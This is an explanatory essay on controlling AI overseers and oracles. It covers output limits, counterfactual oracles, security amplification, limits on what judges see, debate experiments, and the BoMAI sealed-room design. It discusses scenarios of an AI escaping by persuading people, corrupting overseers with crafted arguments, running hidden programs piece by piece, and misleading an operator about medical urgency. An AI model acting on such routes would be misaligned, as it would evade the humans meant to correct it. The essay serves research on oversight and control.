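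Ratings that reflect the size of a harm need a fine scale. In the worked example, suppose the engineer gives 0 to a catastrophe, 100 to a good result, and scores in proportion to value in between. Doing nothing then gets 99. If she can enter only whole numbers, a good plan scores just one point more than doing nothing, and she can't show that one good plan is slightly better than another. The company could give her a larger range of numbers, but then each score would carry more information, which would let a hostile overseer steer the AI more precisely.

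Christiano also gives the imagined Hugh only a few hours to think. With much longer, Hugh might come to care less about the real world or become convinced that he was living in a simulation. The time limit is meant to keep his values from drifting, so it partly serves as motivation control.

### The best case for limiting outputs

Armstrong and O'Rourke try to show that limits on an oracle's output can work no matter how intelligent the oracle is. They assume that it would get the most reward possible by escaping, and that at least one of the answers it could give would eventually lead people to release it. They describe two designs in which it would still give useful answers.

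The low-bandwidth oracle has to choose its answer from a list of harmless ones, which might be just "yes" and "no". For more general questions, the designers could estimate the length of the shortest harmful message and allow only shorter answers. This is a very pure form of option control, because the oracle would still prefer to escape but no permitted answer lets it.

Even with a safe list, the oracle must pursue only the reward for its next answer, since otherwise it could build something dangerous out of a series of safe answers. The designers also have to settle the reward for one answer before they ask for another that depends on it. Armstrong and O'Rourke imagine a question with 1,024 possible answers, which takes ten bits to answer, and designers who trust only messages of up to five bits. If the designers ask two oracles for half the answer each and can't check either half separately,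 each oracle can supply half of a dangerous message.

Armstrong and O'Rourke also want questions whose best answer would be the same if the oracle said nothing, which is a harder condition for an overseer to meet. The worst questions are those where naming an unlikely outcome makes it likely. An overseer's choice of plan has this effect, because the company carries out the plan she picks. Armstrong and O'Rourke's example of funding research suggests a partial remedy. The funder supports both the oracle's pick and a project chosen at random, and rewards the oracle according to how much better its pick turns out. A company could similarly try the overseer's preferred plan and a random one on copies of its servers.

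The reward would give an overseer who wants it a reason to choose well, but it wouldn't make the list of plans safe. If one of the plans is catastrophic, an answer only two bits long could select it and cause the catastrophe. Someone has to check the plans before the overseer sees them, and if that person could reliably remove every catastrophic plan, a hostile overseer could do little harm by choosing among the rest.

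Another difficulty is that outsiders could give an oracle its reward. In *Contest*, a 2019 post, Armstrong offered $1,000 for good questions to ask these oracles. A commenter imagined asking an oracle to choose from a list of actions, one of which would stop a hostile AI that was about to take over. The oracle would recommend a different action, because the hostile AI could give it the maximum reward after taking over.

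The counterfactual oracle can give answers of any length, but it earns nothing from the answers that people read. Usually the system shuts down with a reward of zero before anyone sees its answer. Occasionally, with a small probability, an "erasure" hides the answer from everyone. An automatic scorer then waits to see what happens and rewards the oracle for accuracy. If F is the quantity in question and o is the answer, the reward can be

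−(F − o)² after an erasure, and 0 otherwise.

The oracle's best answer is the expected value of F in cases where nobody reads the answer. The oracle gains nothing by manipulating a reader, because its episode ends before anyone reads the answer.

Armstrong and O'Rourke trained a small neural network on this principle to predict the profits of 26 fictional companies. If people saw a prediction, the company's profit became 70% of what it would have been plus 60% of the prediction. For example, a company that would have made 6 made 7.8 if people saw a prediction of 6. The network's error fell to zero for the predictions that nobody saw and stayed above zero for the others. This was intended, because the network was learning to predict what profits would be if nobody saw its predictions.

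An overseer could work in the same way by forecasting how well each plan would turn out, with the company's software blocking plans with bad forecasts. The forecasts would be useful as long as a plan's success doesn't depend on anyone having read them. But Armstrong and O'Rourke note that an oracle gives useful answers about a medical treatment only if people actually test the treatment after an erasure. Similarly, the company would have to run the plan whenever it erased a forecast, even if the plan was catastrophic.

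If 1% of proposals in the worked example led to erasures, the expected value would fall only from 99 to 98, but in one of every 10,000 cases the company would carry out a catastrophic proposal with nobody to stop it. The company also couldn't safely ask a second AI of the same kind to assess the plan. Armstrong and O'Rourke warn that an oracle might expect to be replaced after an erasure, and its answer would then describe a world in which people read the replacement's answer.

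Running the erased plans on test servers would avoid the damage if the tests are realistic and the overseer can't manipulate the automatic scorer. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) proposes a version in which erasures happen only in the imaginary world that the system uses for planning. People can then read every real answer, but the quality of the answers presumably depends on how well the imaginary world matches the real one.

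None of this would restrain an overseer who cares about what happens after the reward stops. A company can end a model's episode before anyone reads its forecast, but it can't be sure that the model cares only about that episode. The engineer certainly cares about more than one day's work, since she will still be there when the company acts on her score. If she wants control of the server agent, a reward of zero for that day won't deter her.

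## Restricting what the overseer can see

Limits on an overseer's verdicts are designed around the motives she already has, but something she reads could change those motives. The server agent's text proposals might include an argument that persuades the engineer to side with the agent, or a threat that frightens her into helping it. She would then use whatever discretion her employer had left her to help the agent. Limits on inputs are meant to keep such text from reaching her, much as courts withhold some evidence from jurors.

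### How one bad input could corrupt many copies

Christiano calls an input of this kind an attack, which he defines in *Universality and security amplification* as a sequence of messages that makes an agent stop behaving cooperatively. He calls an agent "corrigible" if it cooperates by being honest, volunteering useful information and following instructions. In *Understanding Iterated Distillation and Amplification*, William Saunders lists misleading philosophical arguments, blackmail and adversarial examples (inputs crafted to cause an error) as possible attacks.

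Christiano was worried about attacks because of iterated amplification, a training method that he and Amodei proposed for tasks that people can't perform or judge directly. An overseer splits a hard question into easier ones and gives them to AI assistants. Developers then train a new model to give the same answers as the overseer and assistants together, but faster. Copies of the new model become the assistants in the next round. After many rounds, the answer to one question may depend on a huge number of simulated overseers.

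Having many copies helps against random failures. Christiano imagines that on one day in a million he might feel an irresistible urge to watch the world burn. If three copies of him vote and their urges are independent, the chance that two or more have the urge on the same day is about 3 in a trillion. But voting doesn't protect against an argument that corrupts one copy, because the same argument will corrupt all three.

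If a corrupted copy can also pass the argument on, more copies increase the risk. When a million copies each work for a day, there is a 63% chance that at least one of them has the urge, and that one might find a way to corrupt the rest. Christiano calls the task of combining cooperative agents into a group that is harder to attack than any of its members "security amplification".

### Breaking questions into harmless pieces

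Christiano's plan is to split every question until the pieces are too simple to contain an attack. If the simplest attack on an individual is more complex than the questions that can't be split further, a group can divide up anything complex enough to be dangerous before a member has to read it. The simplest attack on the group is then more complex than the simplest attack on an individual. Christiano hopes that building groups out of groups would raise this minimum complexity repeatedly, until no attack of feasible complexity remained.

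For this to work, the copies have to handle long proposals without reading them. Suppose the engineer receives a note asking her to score the proposal in envelope A. She leaves the envelope closed and asks a colleague whether the command inside changes any permissions. The colleague opens it and finds only a few smaller envelopes, one for each part of the command, which he passes on with questions of his own. Each person reads a short question and some labels, so nobody reads the agent's whole text. Christiano's version of this procedure, called meta-execution, uses copies of an overseer in place of colleagues.

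The plan also needs a measure of complexity by which the pieces are simpler than the whole. Christiano imagines choosing a question at random by a mixture of non-malicious methods, and defines the complexity of a question Q as −log µ(Q), where µ(Q) is the probability of choosing Q. With logarithms to base 2, a question with a 1 in 1,024 chance of being chosen has a complexity of 10 bits.

Half the time, the random process chooses a question and then picks one of the sub-questions that arise in answering it. A sub-question that arises from many different questions is therefore likely to come up, which makes it simple by this measure. If each question has N sub-questions, the probability of a particular sub-question Q′ satisfies

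µ(Q′) > Σ µ(Qᵢ) / 2N,

where the sum covers all the questions Qᵢ that lead to Q′. So Q′ is simpler than the question it came from as long as that question contributes no more than 1/(2N) of the sum. With 16 sub-questions, 2N is 32, and at least 32 equally likely proposals would have to lead to the same sub-question. In other words, the sub-question must leave out about five bits of information about the proposal. "Does this line delete a file?" would easily qualify, but a question that names the customer, the month and the folder might not. Christiano himself is sure that this isn't the right definition and expects somebody to find a better one.

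### How many inputs can anyone check?

The last step is to check that the overseer responds safely to the simple questions. Christiano feels "pretty safe" relying on 10⁸ queries to contain no attack and "pretty unsafe" with numbers like 10³⁰. He doesn't know where in between attacks would start to appear. These are intuitions about a thoughtful overseer whom others have briefed on every danger they can think of, and nobody has measured the threshold.

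The table shows what each of the two numbers would mean as the size of a set of permitted inputs. The comparisons with words and pixels come from Saunders.

| | 10⁸ inputs | 10³⁰ inputs |
|---|---|---|
| Information in one input | about 27 bits | about 100 bits |
| Words from a vocabulary of 10,000 | 2 | 7 |
| Pixels in 16 shades of grey | 6 | 24 |
| Time to check at one minute each, day and night | 190 years | 2 × 10²⁴ years |
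| Person-years to check at 200,000 inputs a year | 500 | 5 × 10²⁴ |

The rate in the last row is Christiano's estimate for someone who handles one query every 30 seconds in a 40-hour week. A thousand reviewers could finish the smaller set in six months. If the overseer is a model that answers in one second, a thousand copies could finish it in about 28 hours. Even a billion copies, each answering a thousand inputs per second, would need about 30 billion years for the larger set.

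Christiano has random testing in mind, not a complete list. He suspects that testers who made a small effort to find weak points would find attacks at least 10 to 1,000 times as often as testers who choose at random, which could reduce the 500 person-years to between 50 person-years and six person-months. If exactly one of 10⁸ equally likely inputs is an attack, however, 10⁸ random draws will miss it 37% of the time, and an adversary who knows about it can use it every time. Checking the complete list is therefore worthwhile when a possibly hostile agent writes the inputs.

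Either way, the checkers have to recognise corrupted responses. They also have to read the inputs, so a successful attack might corrupt the checkers too.

### High- and low-bandwidth overseers

Saunders noticed that Christiano's readers could picture the overseer in two quite different ways. A high-bandwidth overseer is a person who has between 15 minutes and a day to deal with an input and can read as much of it as time allows. A low-bandwidth overseer may process only inputs from a finite set, including the answers to her own sub-questions, and passes everything else along unread. A low-bandwidth oracle is different because the limit is on its answers, which must come from a short list.

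The engineer who reads a whole proposal in ten minutes is a high-bandwidth overseer. She remains one even if the company hides the agent's written arguments from her, because the commands alone can vary in far more ways than anyone could check beforehand. Hiding the arguments may still protect her from most manipulation, but it doesn't give the kind of assurance Christiano wants.

According to Saunders, developers could build some version of a high-bandwidth system today, and it would benefit from human common sense, but corruption could spread from one copy to the others. To use low-bandwidth overseers, developers would first have to work out how to split tasks into tiny pieces, what "corrigible" means, and how to reason explicitly about difficult philosophical questions. Christiano considers low-bandwidth oversight the most likely solution to the security problem, though he thinks other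 techniques might make the final trained model secure even if the overseer isn't. Saunders warns against assuming that a single design has both the feasibility of the high-bandwidth version and the security of the low-bandwidth one. Saunders also became more nervous about the whole approach after working through the distinction.

He also points out that if the set of inputs is finite, someone could record the human overseer's response to every permitted input and replace her with the resulting lookup table. Any task that no number of copies of the table could do is therefore also beyond any number of copies of the low-bandwidth overseer.

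The table would help a company that doesn't trust its overseer, because nobody can bribe or threaten a table and other people can audit every entry. The engineer could still sabotage it while filling it in, but the sabotage would be recorded in the entries. She would also have to give the same answer to an input wherever it came up, without knowing whether the input was part of a routine clean-up or a request for the administrator's password.

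The drawback is that any intelligence has to come from how the system combines the entries. Christiano asks whether such an overseer would be "universal", meaning that enough copies working together could become arbitrarily smart. If humans are universal at all, a table covering every question a person could articulate in a lifetime would be enough, but finding a small table that would be enough is much harder. He thinks that if amplification works well, there is about a 50% chance that it will use a small core of reasoning that people understand, and a 50% chance that it will use a messy one learned from humans.

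### Knowledge that depends on seeing the whole

Wei Dai raised the most direct objection, using the example of translation. Someone who has learned French from thousands of sentences can translate a new one without being able to explain how. If she splits the sentence among people who each see only two words, none of them can use that skill. Christiano accepts this loss and would keep splitting tasks even if the system eventually knew no French and could only recommend a dictionary. He calls the result an "impoverished overseer", who can respond only to the billion most common queries.

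Wei Dai argued that restricting what the overseer sees loses much more than competence at particular tasks. People also rely on knowledge they can't put into words when they work out what a request means. An overseer with a shallow grasp of language may not notice that a sentence is ambiguous, and so may take requests too literally. Being helpful also depends on this kind of knowledge, because it involves working out what another person cares about and weighing that against the literal request. An engineer who reads "free some space before Friday's audit" sees that she shouldn't approve deleting the logs. If one colleague sees only "free some space" and another sees only "Friday's audit", neither has a reason to object to the deletion.

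Christiano invited criticism of his approach in *Prize for probable problems* and awarded $5,000 for Wei Dai's post and the surrounding discussion. His main answer was that a system can get the missing knowledge from outside, for instance by consulting a human translator. Wei Dai replied that outside experts would face the same problem, because whole passages might corrupt them and fragments wouldn't let them use their tacit knowledge. Christiano had already acknowledged a trade-off, but he thought keeping it separate from training the agent was an improvement.

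In the discussion, Christiano also distinguished incompetence from bad intent. If an AI hacks a bank to make money for its user because it doesn't realise the user would object, he counted that as a failure of competence. The AI would be incorrigible if it hid the hack to avoid being corrected. He hoped to start with a small core that never works against its user and let competence grow through amplification. Never working against the user may be a reasonable standard for an assistant, but an overseer's job is to judge well, so a reviewer who lets the agent delete the logs has failed even if she meant no harm.

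Christiano's best evidence that small pieces can be enough is a game, which Saunders quotes him describing. Two debaters try to convince a judge of what is in an image the judge can't see. One says it shows a cat because the ears are pointed, and supports this with the simpler claim that two lines meeting at about 60 degrees separate the left ear from the background. The claims get simpler until the debaters disagree about a single pixel, which the judge may then look at. Christiano had played three rounds and believed an honest debater could win quite easily. A system could follow the same chain of claims in reverse, from pixels to lines to ears to "cat", without any part of the system seeing the whole image.

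Three rounds are not much evidence, and the game is easiest when the dispute comes down to a pixel. Two debaters might agree on the colour of every pixel and still disagree about whether a dark patch is a nose or fur. Pixels also won't help much with Friday's audit, where the disagreement would be about what somebody meant.

### Well-meaning parts and the system they form

Even if every copy reads only harmless inputs and responds to them well, the system they form could still behave badly. Yudkowsky makes this argument in a critique on the website of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). He borrows a thought experiment from the philosopher John Searle, in which an English speaker follows written rules for manipulating Chinese symbols. Searle used it to argue that such a system doesn't understand Chinese. Yudkowsky thinks the system can understand Chinese even though the person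 doesn't, and that the person therefore can't express his own taste when the system orders in a restaurant.

By the same reasoning, an overseer's good intentions affect only what she understands. Yudkowsky imagines a "Chinese Room Bureaucracy" of people who each live for one day, pass messages to one another and never see the overall plan. He asks how workers who start the day knowing only arithmetic and can learn algebra by evening could together invent an advanced method of training neural networks that depends on calculus. If they did, they would probably be running a program that none of them understood, and none could tell whether the result served a good purpose.

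Christiano replied that his argument never relied on good parts always making a good whole. In his view, a system goes wrong because of particular optimisation pressures inside it. He wants to start with weak agents that do no harmful optimisation, combine them in a way that adds ability without adding harmful optimisation, and repeat the process. He agreed that well-meaning agents could carry out harmful optimisation without noticing. He thought his real disagreement with Yudkowsky was about how far people can break intellectual work into pieces, and he proposed to settle that by experiment.

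In an example of this danger from his own essay, one copy answers "What does the user want?" and another works out which behaviour is best according to that answer. Suppose the engineer's colleagues report that the company wants free disk space. Somebody else then looks for the plan that frees the most space, and finds that it is to delete everything and lock out the administrators who might restore it. Everyone has answered honestly, but the plan would harm the company. Christiano later suggested asking what to do *given that* the list of wants is only a best guess, which leaves a reason to check with the user. But somebody has to recognise that the original question was dangerous, and a colleague who sees only one step may not.

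Christiano awarded Eric Langlois $3,000 in the same competition for raising a related problem. A system that can combine simple steps flexibly enough to answer general questions can probably also run any computer program. An attacker might therefore hide a program in data that no copy reads as a whole and get the system to execute it piece by piece, without corrupting any individual copy. Limiting inputs therefore protects the individual overseer better than the organisation she belongs to, and could even help the attacker, because no copy sees enough to recognise the program.

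### Judges without the evidence

Recent experiments give some idea of what an overseer misses when it can't see all the evidence. In *The Anatomy of a Blind Spot* (2026), Kumar, Pothuneedi and Bandak of the company Hosho used language models as judges to find errors in other models' output, with and without the source material that the output was supposed to respect. In one case, a user asked what it costs to add a second floor to a house, and the system answered that the passages it was given didn't say. A judge that saw only this cautious answer found nothing wrong with it in three separate runs. When the judge also saw the passages, it noticed that one of them gave a price range.

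On LLM-AggreFact, a collection of labelled claims, three judges scored between 0.565 and 0.587 without the source and between 0.775 and 0.795 with it, where 0.5 is chance. The most expensive judge cost 10 to 17 times as much as the cheapest, but the worst judge with the source still beat the best one without it. A smarter overseer can't make up for missing evidence, because if a harmless proposal and a dangerous one look identical from inside the box, she has to treat them the same way.

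However, when the judges saw only the most relevant 11% of the source, they still found 98% of the errors that they found with all of it. Mixing the right source with ten irrelevant documents reduced the share of errors found by 2 to 5 percentage points. A plausible but wrong document of the same length raised the number of false complaints per error-free answer from 12.4 to 20.9. A company might therefore be able to hide most of a proposal from the overseer and still catch nearly as many errors, provided that it can identify the part that matters. But 11% of a long document is still far more than the two words that a limit of 10⁸ inputs allows.

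Missing evidence matters more when the overseen agent acts on the verdict. Kumar and colleagues had a system revise its work in response to a judge that couldn't see the instructions, and the share of requirements the work met fell from 84% to 70%. Telling the system to revise, with no feedback, raised the share to 87%, and an accurate list of the failures raised it to 90%. Each further round of blind feedback made the work worse. The damage was nearly as great when the judge saw the user's request but not the specific constraints. An overseer who sees very little could therefore be worse than none, at least if the agent does what she says.

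Only 32 of the 81 predictions the researchers tested met the numerical standard set in advance, so the measurements are more convincing than the theory behind them. Nobody in these experiments was trying to corrupt the judge, so the results show what can be lost by limiting inputs but not how much protection the limit provides.

### Who chooses what the overseer sees

If an overseer can see only a small part of the evidence, whoever selects that part has considerable power over her verdict. In an early version of Christiano's image game, described by OpenAI, the judge was a program trained to recognise handwritten digits from six randomly chosen non-black pixels. Two AI debaters who could see the whole image took turns choosing which pixels to reveal to the judge.

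*Quantilized debate and consultancy in image environments* reports a more elaborate experiment, in which a small neural network saw only four of the 36 cells in each image. It recognised 60.6% of handwritten digits when the cells were random and 99.2% when an ideal helper chose them, as many as a stronger network that saw the whole image. But the helper may partly have been signalling the answer to the small network instead of showing it good evidence. There are 58,905 ways to choose four cells out of 36, so the choice alone can carry almost 16 bits, and naming one of ten digits takes fewer than four.

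An adviser with other aims can use the same freedom to mislead. The researchers next had a lone adviser claim what the image showed and reveal the four cells that best supported its claim. Its reward depended on the judge's confidence, whether or not its claim was true. As they increased its skill from random to the best possible, it named the right answer less often, by 3.1 percentage points on ordinary digits and by up to 22.8 on other sets of images. When an opponent chose half of the cells, accuracy stayed roughly level as skill increased. At full skill, the debaters were more accurate than the lone adviser by 4.8 to 22.9 points.

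This result supports giving a restricted overseer two opposed sources of information less strongly than it seems to. The debaters were never more than 2.9 points better than an average over random choices of cells, so the opponent mostly kept the adviser from exploiting the judge's mistakes. When the researchers also trained judges on evidence that the adviser or debaters had chosen, debate lost its advantage. On digits, a trained judge that knew the adviser's claim reached 94.4% with a lone adviser and at most 94.1% with debaters. It had learned to believe the adviser most of the time while still putting a lying adviser at a disadvantage. Training this judge required the correct answers, though, and a company that had those for its server agent's proposals would have little need for an overseer.

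Random selection works for digits because most parts of a digit contain information about it. The researchers point out that random lines from a book would rarely answer a particular question. Random lines from a long server command would likewise rarely include the one dangerous line, so a company that limits its overseer to excerpts has to decide who picks them. If the server agent picks them, the overseer at least needs to know that.

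Debate may help people more than it helps AI overseers. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) summarises earlier experiments in which debaters could read a text hidden from the judge. In several of these, debate worked better than a lone adviser, but its benefits were inconsistent in experiments without a hidden text. The paper's own judges had no text hidden from them but knew less than the debaters. The debaters were two copies of Claude Opus 4.5 arguing about unfamiliar science and technology, each with three turns of up to 100 words. About half of the judges began with a false belief about the general topic.

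After reading a debate, the human judges' accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%. With a lone adviser, it fell from 51.3% to 48.8%, which could easily be due to chance. When Carro and colleagues used AI judges without giving them a prior belief, GPT-5.2's accuracy rose from 84.9% to 90.4%, while Claude Sonnet 4's fell from 85.3% to about 79%, although the fall was not statistically significant. A company that replaces its engineer with a model can't assume that two opposed advisers will make up for information the model lacks.

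## Sealing the overseer in a room with the AI

Hiding text from an overseer protects her from manipulation but leaves her poorly informed. Another kind of box lets the AI send her any message but stops her from acting on it until her actions can no longer earn the AI any reward. Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter proposed this design, called Boxed Myopic Artificial Intelligence (BoMAI), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence* (2019) and developed it further in *Intelligence and Unambitiousness Using Algorithmic Information Theory* (2021). BoMAI is a mathematical idealisation that no real computer could run, but it is defined precisely enough for them to prove theorems about it.

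### The room and the episode

BoMAI runs on a computer in a sealed room with a human operator, who is its overseer. The AI prints text on a screen, and the operator types a reply and rates the AI with a reward between 0 and 1. The computer has no outside connection, and no information can leave the room while the door is shut. The operator can press a button to open the door at any time, but the episode ends before the door opens, and the AI gets a reward of 0 for every remaining step. Each episode also has a time limit. The next one begins only when an operator starts it, which locks the door again.

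Like the oracles that Armstrong and O'Rourke studied, an AI that maximises reward normally has a reason to escape. If it can talk to someone who is free to use another computer, it might persuade them to run a program that takes over the world and gives the AI maximum reward from then on.

Cohen and colleagues argue that BoMAI would have no such reason. It chooses its actions only to maximise reward in the current episode, and it can't affect the outside world until the operator leaves. By then the episode is over and the AI has received all of its reward, so changing the outside world can't increase that reward.

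An example with invented numbers shows why the design needs both the room and the limit on which rewards count. An episode has ten steps, and honest work earns the AI 0.6 per step. After three steps, the AI could instead persuade the engineer to leave the room and run a program that gives the AI a reward of 1 at every later step that counts.

| Arrangement | Total reward for honest work | Total reward for sending her out |
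|---|---|---|
| Sealed room, AI values one episode | 6 | 1.8 |
| No sealed room, AI values one episode | 6 | 8.8 |
| Sealed room, AI values 100 episodes | 600 | 991.8 |

Without the room, the engineer can run the program while the episode continues. Even with the room, an AI that cares about reward in later episodes gives up the rest of today's reward to get 99 perfect episodes.

Sealing the room is a form of option control, but limiting the AI's objective to the current episode is motivation control. BoMAI still maximizes its reward within the episode, and power outside the room doesn't increase that reward.

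### What the AI has to believe

The four-step argument is about what would really happen, but the AI acts on what it believes would happen. BoMAI starts with an enormous collection of world-models, which are rules that take everything that has happened so far and the AI's next action, and give a probability for each possible reply and reward. Each model has a starting weight, and BoMAI updates the weights by Bayes' rule, so models that predict well gain weight relative to the others. At the start of each episode, BoMAI takes the model with the most weight and chooses the plan that this model predicts will earn the most reward.

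The AI can't learn from experience whether its reward is the number the operator types or the number the computer's memory eventually holds, because both models make the same predictions as long as nobody has tampered with the memory. If the AI believes the second model, it has a reason to trick the operator into causing such tampering after she leaves. Rewards recorded before the door opens can still be changed afterwards, because they are stored in silicon, which Cohen and colleagues call "a famously mutable substrate".

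The AI's starting weights have to favour world-models in which reward depends only on what happens in the room, so the designers penalise memory use. Each world-model is a simple program that outputs rewards only during an episode, when it is limited to a scratchpad with a fixed number of cells, ℓ. Between episodes it can use a second, unlimited scratchpad. A model in which only the room matters can treat the outside world as frozen during the episode and update it afterwards on the unlimited scratchpad. A model in which the episode's reward depends on what the operator does after leaving has to compute those actions on the small scratchpad, which should take more cells.

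In the 2021 version, the starting weight of a model is proportional to

β^Space / (S² × N),

where S is the number of internal states in the program, N is the number of programs with that many states, and Space is ℓ + log₂ S. The designers choose β between 0 and 1, and a smaller β penalises memory more heavily. If two programs have the same number of states but one needs 20 more cells, its weight is lower by a factor of about a million when β is 0.5, and by a factor of 10²⁰ when β is 0.1. As long as the two make the same predictions, no amount of experience changes that ratio.

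### Learning from a human mentor

BoMAI also has to find out which actions earn reward, so in some episodes a human mentor, who is not the operator, chooses all of its actions. Cohen explains in *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* (2019) that the AI doesn't choose its own experiments because a sufficiently curious AI would have to try killing everyone to check that this wasn't "a weird cheat code".

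The probability that the mentor takes over an episode is

p = min(1, η × expected information gain),

where η is a constant. The expected information gain measures how much the AI expects the episode to change its beliefs about the world and about how the mentor behaves. The first theorem is that if the AI adds up p² over all episodes, the expected total is finite. The proof relies on the AI starting with a finite amount of uncertainty, so that it has only a finite amount to learn. An episode has probability p of being the mentor's, and the expected gain from a mentor's episode is at least proportional to p, so each episode uses up the supply at a rate of at least a constant times p².

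If p were 1/i in the i-th episode, for example, the total would be about 1.6, and the mentor could expect about 14 calls in the first million episodes. The theorem doesn't require the calls to ever stop, although a company satisfied with the AI's performance could dismiss the mentor.

The total could still be very large. Its upper bound is η times the AI's initial uncertainty, divided by the product of two starting weights, that of the true world-model and that of the mentor's true way of behaving. If this product is 10⁻³⁰ and the rest of the formula equals 1, the mentor could control the first 10³⁰ episodes without exceeding the bound. A heavier memory penalty raises the bound, because the true model also needs memory. If that model needs 1,000 cells, lowering β from 0.5 to 0.1 adds about 700 digits to the bound.

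According to the next two theorems, the AI's predictions become arbitrarily accurate, both for when the mentor acts and for when the AI acts. The fourth theorem, which follows from these, is that the AI can't keep earning noticeably less reward than the mentor. The AI picks the plan its model rates best, and one available plan is to do what the mentor would do, so the AI will do at least about as well as the mentor once its model predicts the results of both accurately. Cohen and colleagues call matching the mentor in this way human-level intelligence, and speculate that BoMAI would become vastly superhuman because people learn so little of what their observations could teach them.

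These four theorems require the possibilities that the AI considers from the start to include the true environment and the mentor's true behavior. To meet this requirement, BoMAI has to simulate the entire world alongside a vast number of alternatives, which is why nobody could run it. The theorems also require the starting weights to have finite entropy, meaning that the AI's initial uncertainty is finite. The 2021 paper proves that the weights on the world-models meet this condition.

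### Why it eventually stops seeking outside power

Cohen and colleagues call a world-model benign if its rewards match something in the real world that doesn't depend on outside events caused by the AI's actions in the same episode. An AI that plans with a benign model has no incentive to influence the outside world, which is what they mean by "unambitious".

The fifth theorem needs another assumption, that any non-benign model that predicts accurately enough what happens under the AI's actual behaviour uses more memory during an episode than the true model. If the assumptions hold, the probability that the AI eventually settles on benign models for good approaches 1 as β approaches 0.

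The proof is by contradiction. After enough episodes, the model with the most weight is very accurate. With a probability that approaches 1 as β shrinks, this model also eventually uses no more memory than the true one. If it weren't benign, then by the assumption it would use more memory than the true one, which contradicts this bound. The theorem also requires that nobody tampers with the computer and that the room is sealed.

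The argument depends mostly on the memory assumption, and there is little evidence for it. The researchers looked at ten simulated tasks on a public leaderboard, such as balancing a pole and walking on two legs. For each task, they took the smallest neural network that scored above the median and compared the width of its widest layer with the number of variables that describe the task. Tasks with more variables generally needed wider networks. A task with three variables needed a width of 8, while two tasks with 24 variables needed 400 and 1,600.

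That is only loosely related to the assumption. Several of the networks learned which actions lead to reward, not how to predict their surroundings. The assumption is also about how a model of the room compares with a model of both the room and the world outside it, whereas the ten tasks are mostly unrelated to one another. Cohen and colleagues "certainly do not claim to settle the matter". They suggest comparing nested environments next, but had not found data for it.

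Cohen offered prizes for good comments on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. The largest, $120, went to Wei Dai for suggesting that a short program might predict accurately by simulating intelligent aliens, who might predict correctly for a long time in order to gain influence later. When Dai commented, BoMAI penalised slow models instead of ones that used a lot of memory, and Cohen conceded that models like this had perhaps a one in five chance of taking over. He considers the newer weights much better. But the unlimited scratchpad still gives simulated aliens plenty of room to think between episodes, so it isn't obvious that they would fail the memory test.

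### An operator with plans of her own

The room restricts the operator's contacts and physical actions for a limited time. It doesn't limit which rewards she can give or what the AI can write to her, apart from the length of each message. She keeps her memory, and when she leaves she can do whatever she could do before. Cohen and colleagues write that "having a human in the loop is not a safety measure" and include her so that the AI can do work that no program can score.

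If the engineer who wants control of the server agent becomes BoMAI's operator, the room does little to stop her. She can ask for the best way to steal the administrator's password without her colleagues noticing, give high rewards for good ideas, and use the plan the next morning. BoMAI would help her because that earns it reward in this episode. She could take over the company's servers even if all five theorems hold and the AI is completely unambitious.

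The AI's reward ends when the engineer leaves the room, while she benefits from her plan only afterward. The room does prevent her from talking to an accomplice or a briber during the session, which may be useful if the company needs her verdict before anyone can influence it.

The company can't solve the problem by letting her take nothing out, because the session is useful only if she leaves with an answer.

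### How long before the guarantee applies?

The fifth theorem gives no time by which the AI will be safe, so it is compatible with a catastrophe in the tenth episode. Cohen and colleagues acknowledge that they can make only informal claims about the early period. They expect the AI to learn quickly that opening the door means no more reward, since the mentor can demonstrate this repeatedly, and to learn it long before it can make elaborate plans for the outside world, which it never sees directly. That is plausible for an AI that starts out knowing nothing, but a language model trained on much of the internet would know a great deal about the outside world before its first episode.

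In comments on the earlier version of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*, Christiano doubted that the proof needed its special treatment of memory. A bad model loses weight whenever its prediction differs from the intended model's and turns out to be wrong. The AI can therefore act on a mistaken belief about tampering only a finite number of times, so trial and error would be enough to prove safety in the limit, provided nothing goes irreversibly wrong first. Cohen replied that he wanted a proof that didn't depend on the AI trying dangerous plans. Christiano still thought the theorem fell short of the intuitive goal, because other problems similar to memory tampering might be avoided only in the limit.

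### How tight the room has to be

Cohen and colleagues include a design for the room and think a nation or a large company could afford to build it. The operator sits in a glass box, surrounded by a near-vacuum, a concrete box, another near-vacuum, and a second concrete box with a Faraday cage around it to block radio waves. She types by blocking laser beams with her hands. If the pressure in either vacuum rises before she has ended the episode, the system erases the computer's memory and blows up the whole structure with her inside. Cohen and colleagues estimate that the job would still be much safer than a coal miner's or an astronaut's.

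The main danger is that vibrations will travel through the supports that hold up the glass box, so the builders would dampen them and then mask them with random noise. The paper also considers whether somebody outside could track the operator's movements by the neutrinos she blocks, but a typical person blocks only one every few years. The design assumes that information can travel only by vibrations, pieces of matter, light or gravitational waves. It also assumes that the operator can't start a nuclear reaction with her body and clothes, or control any particles she emits that pass through glass.

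One commenter on *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI* didn't trust a door with a kill switch to hold a superintelligent AI. The commenter thought the real protection was that the AI could easily manipulate the operator into giving it the maximum reward, so it had no reason to try anything harder. On this view, a more resistant operator would make escape more attractive. Cohen replied that the setup is safe because the AI has no goals outside the box, which is true only if the box is secure. He agreed that the setup wasn't safe if the commenter was right about the door.

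A small leak might still be harmless. The AI has nothing to gain from it unless the leak's effects can get back into the room and change the reward before the episode ends, so a short time limit offers some protection.

### Judging an answer without leaving

The operator has to reward the answer before she can test it outside, so BoMAI tries to be convincing, and correctness helps only as far as she can recognise it. Wei Dai gave an example in the discussion of *Asymptotically Unambitious AGI*. If the operator describes her symptoms and asks whether she needs emergency treatment, the AI has an incentive to answer "no" even if the truth is "yes", because a "yes" would make her leave and end its reward.

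Cohen accepted that BoMAI suits only tasks that an operator can score without leaving. He didn't think this was dangerous, because people can learn from a bad answer and try again. A cancer researcher could ask for a research proposal, test it outside and come back better informed. She could also use the next session to ask for the best argument that the proposal will fail. Wei Dai objected that this argument would also be designed to convince her, so she would need a reply to it, and then a reply to the reply, through a rapidly growing tree of arguments. Christiano worried that someone who gets only convincing answers will fall behind people whose AI advisers have fewer restrictions.

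Cohen and colleagues describe a variant in which the operator gives no reward. At the end of each episode, she reads a description of a possible event and enters c, the probability she now gives it. The AI tries to maximise the expected value of

log c if the event happens, and log(1 − c) if it doesn't.

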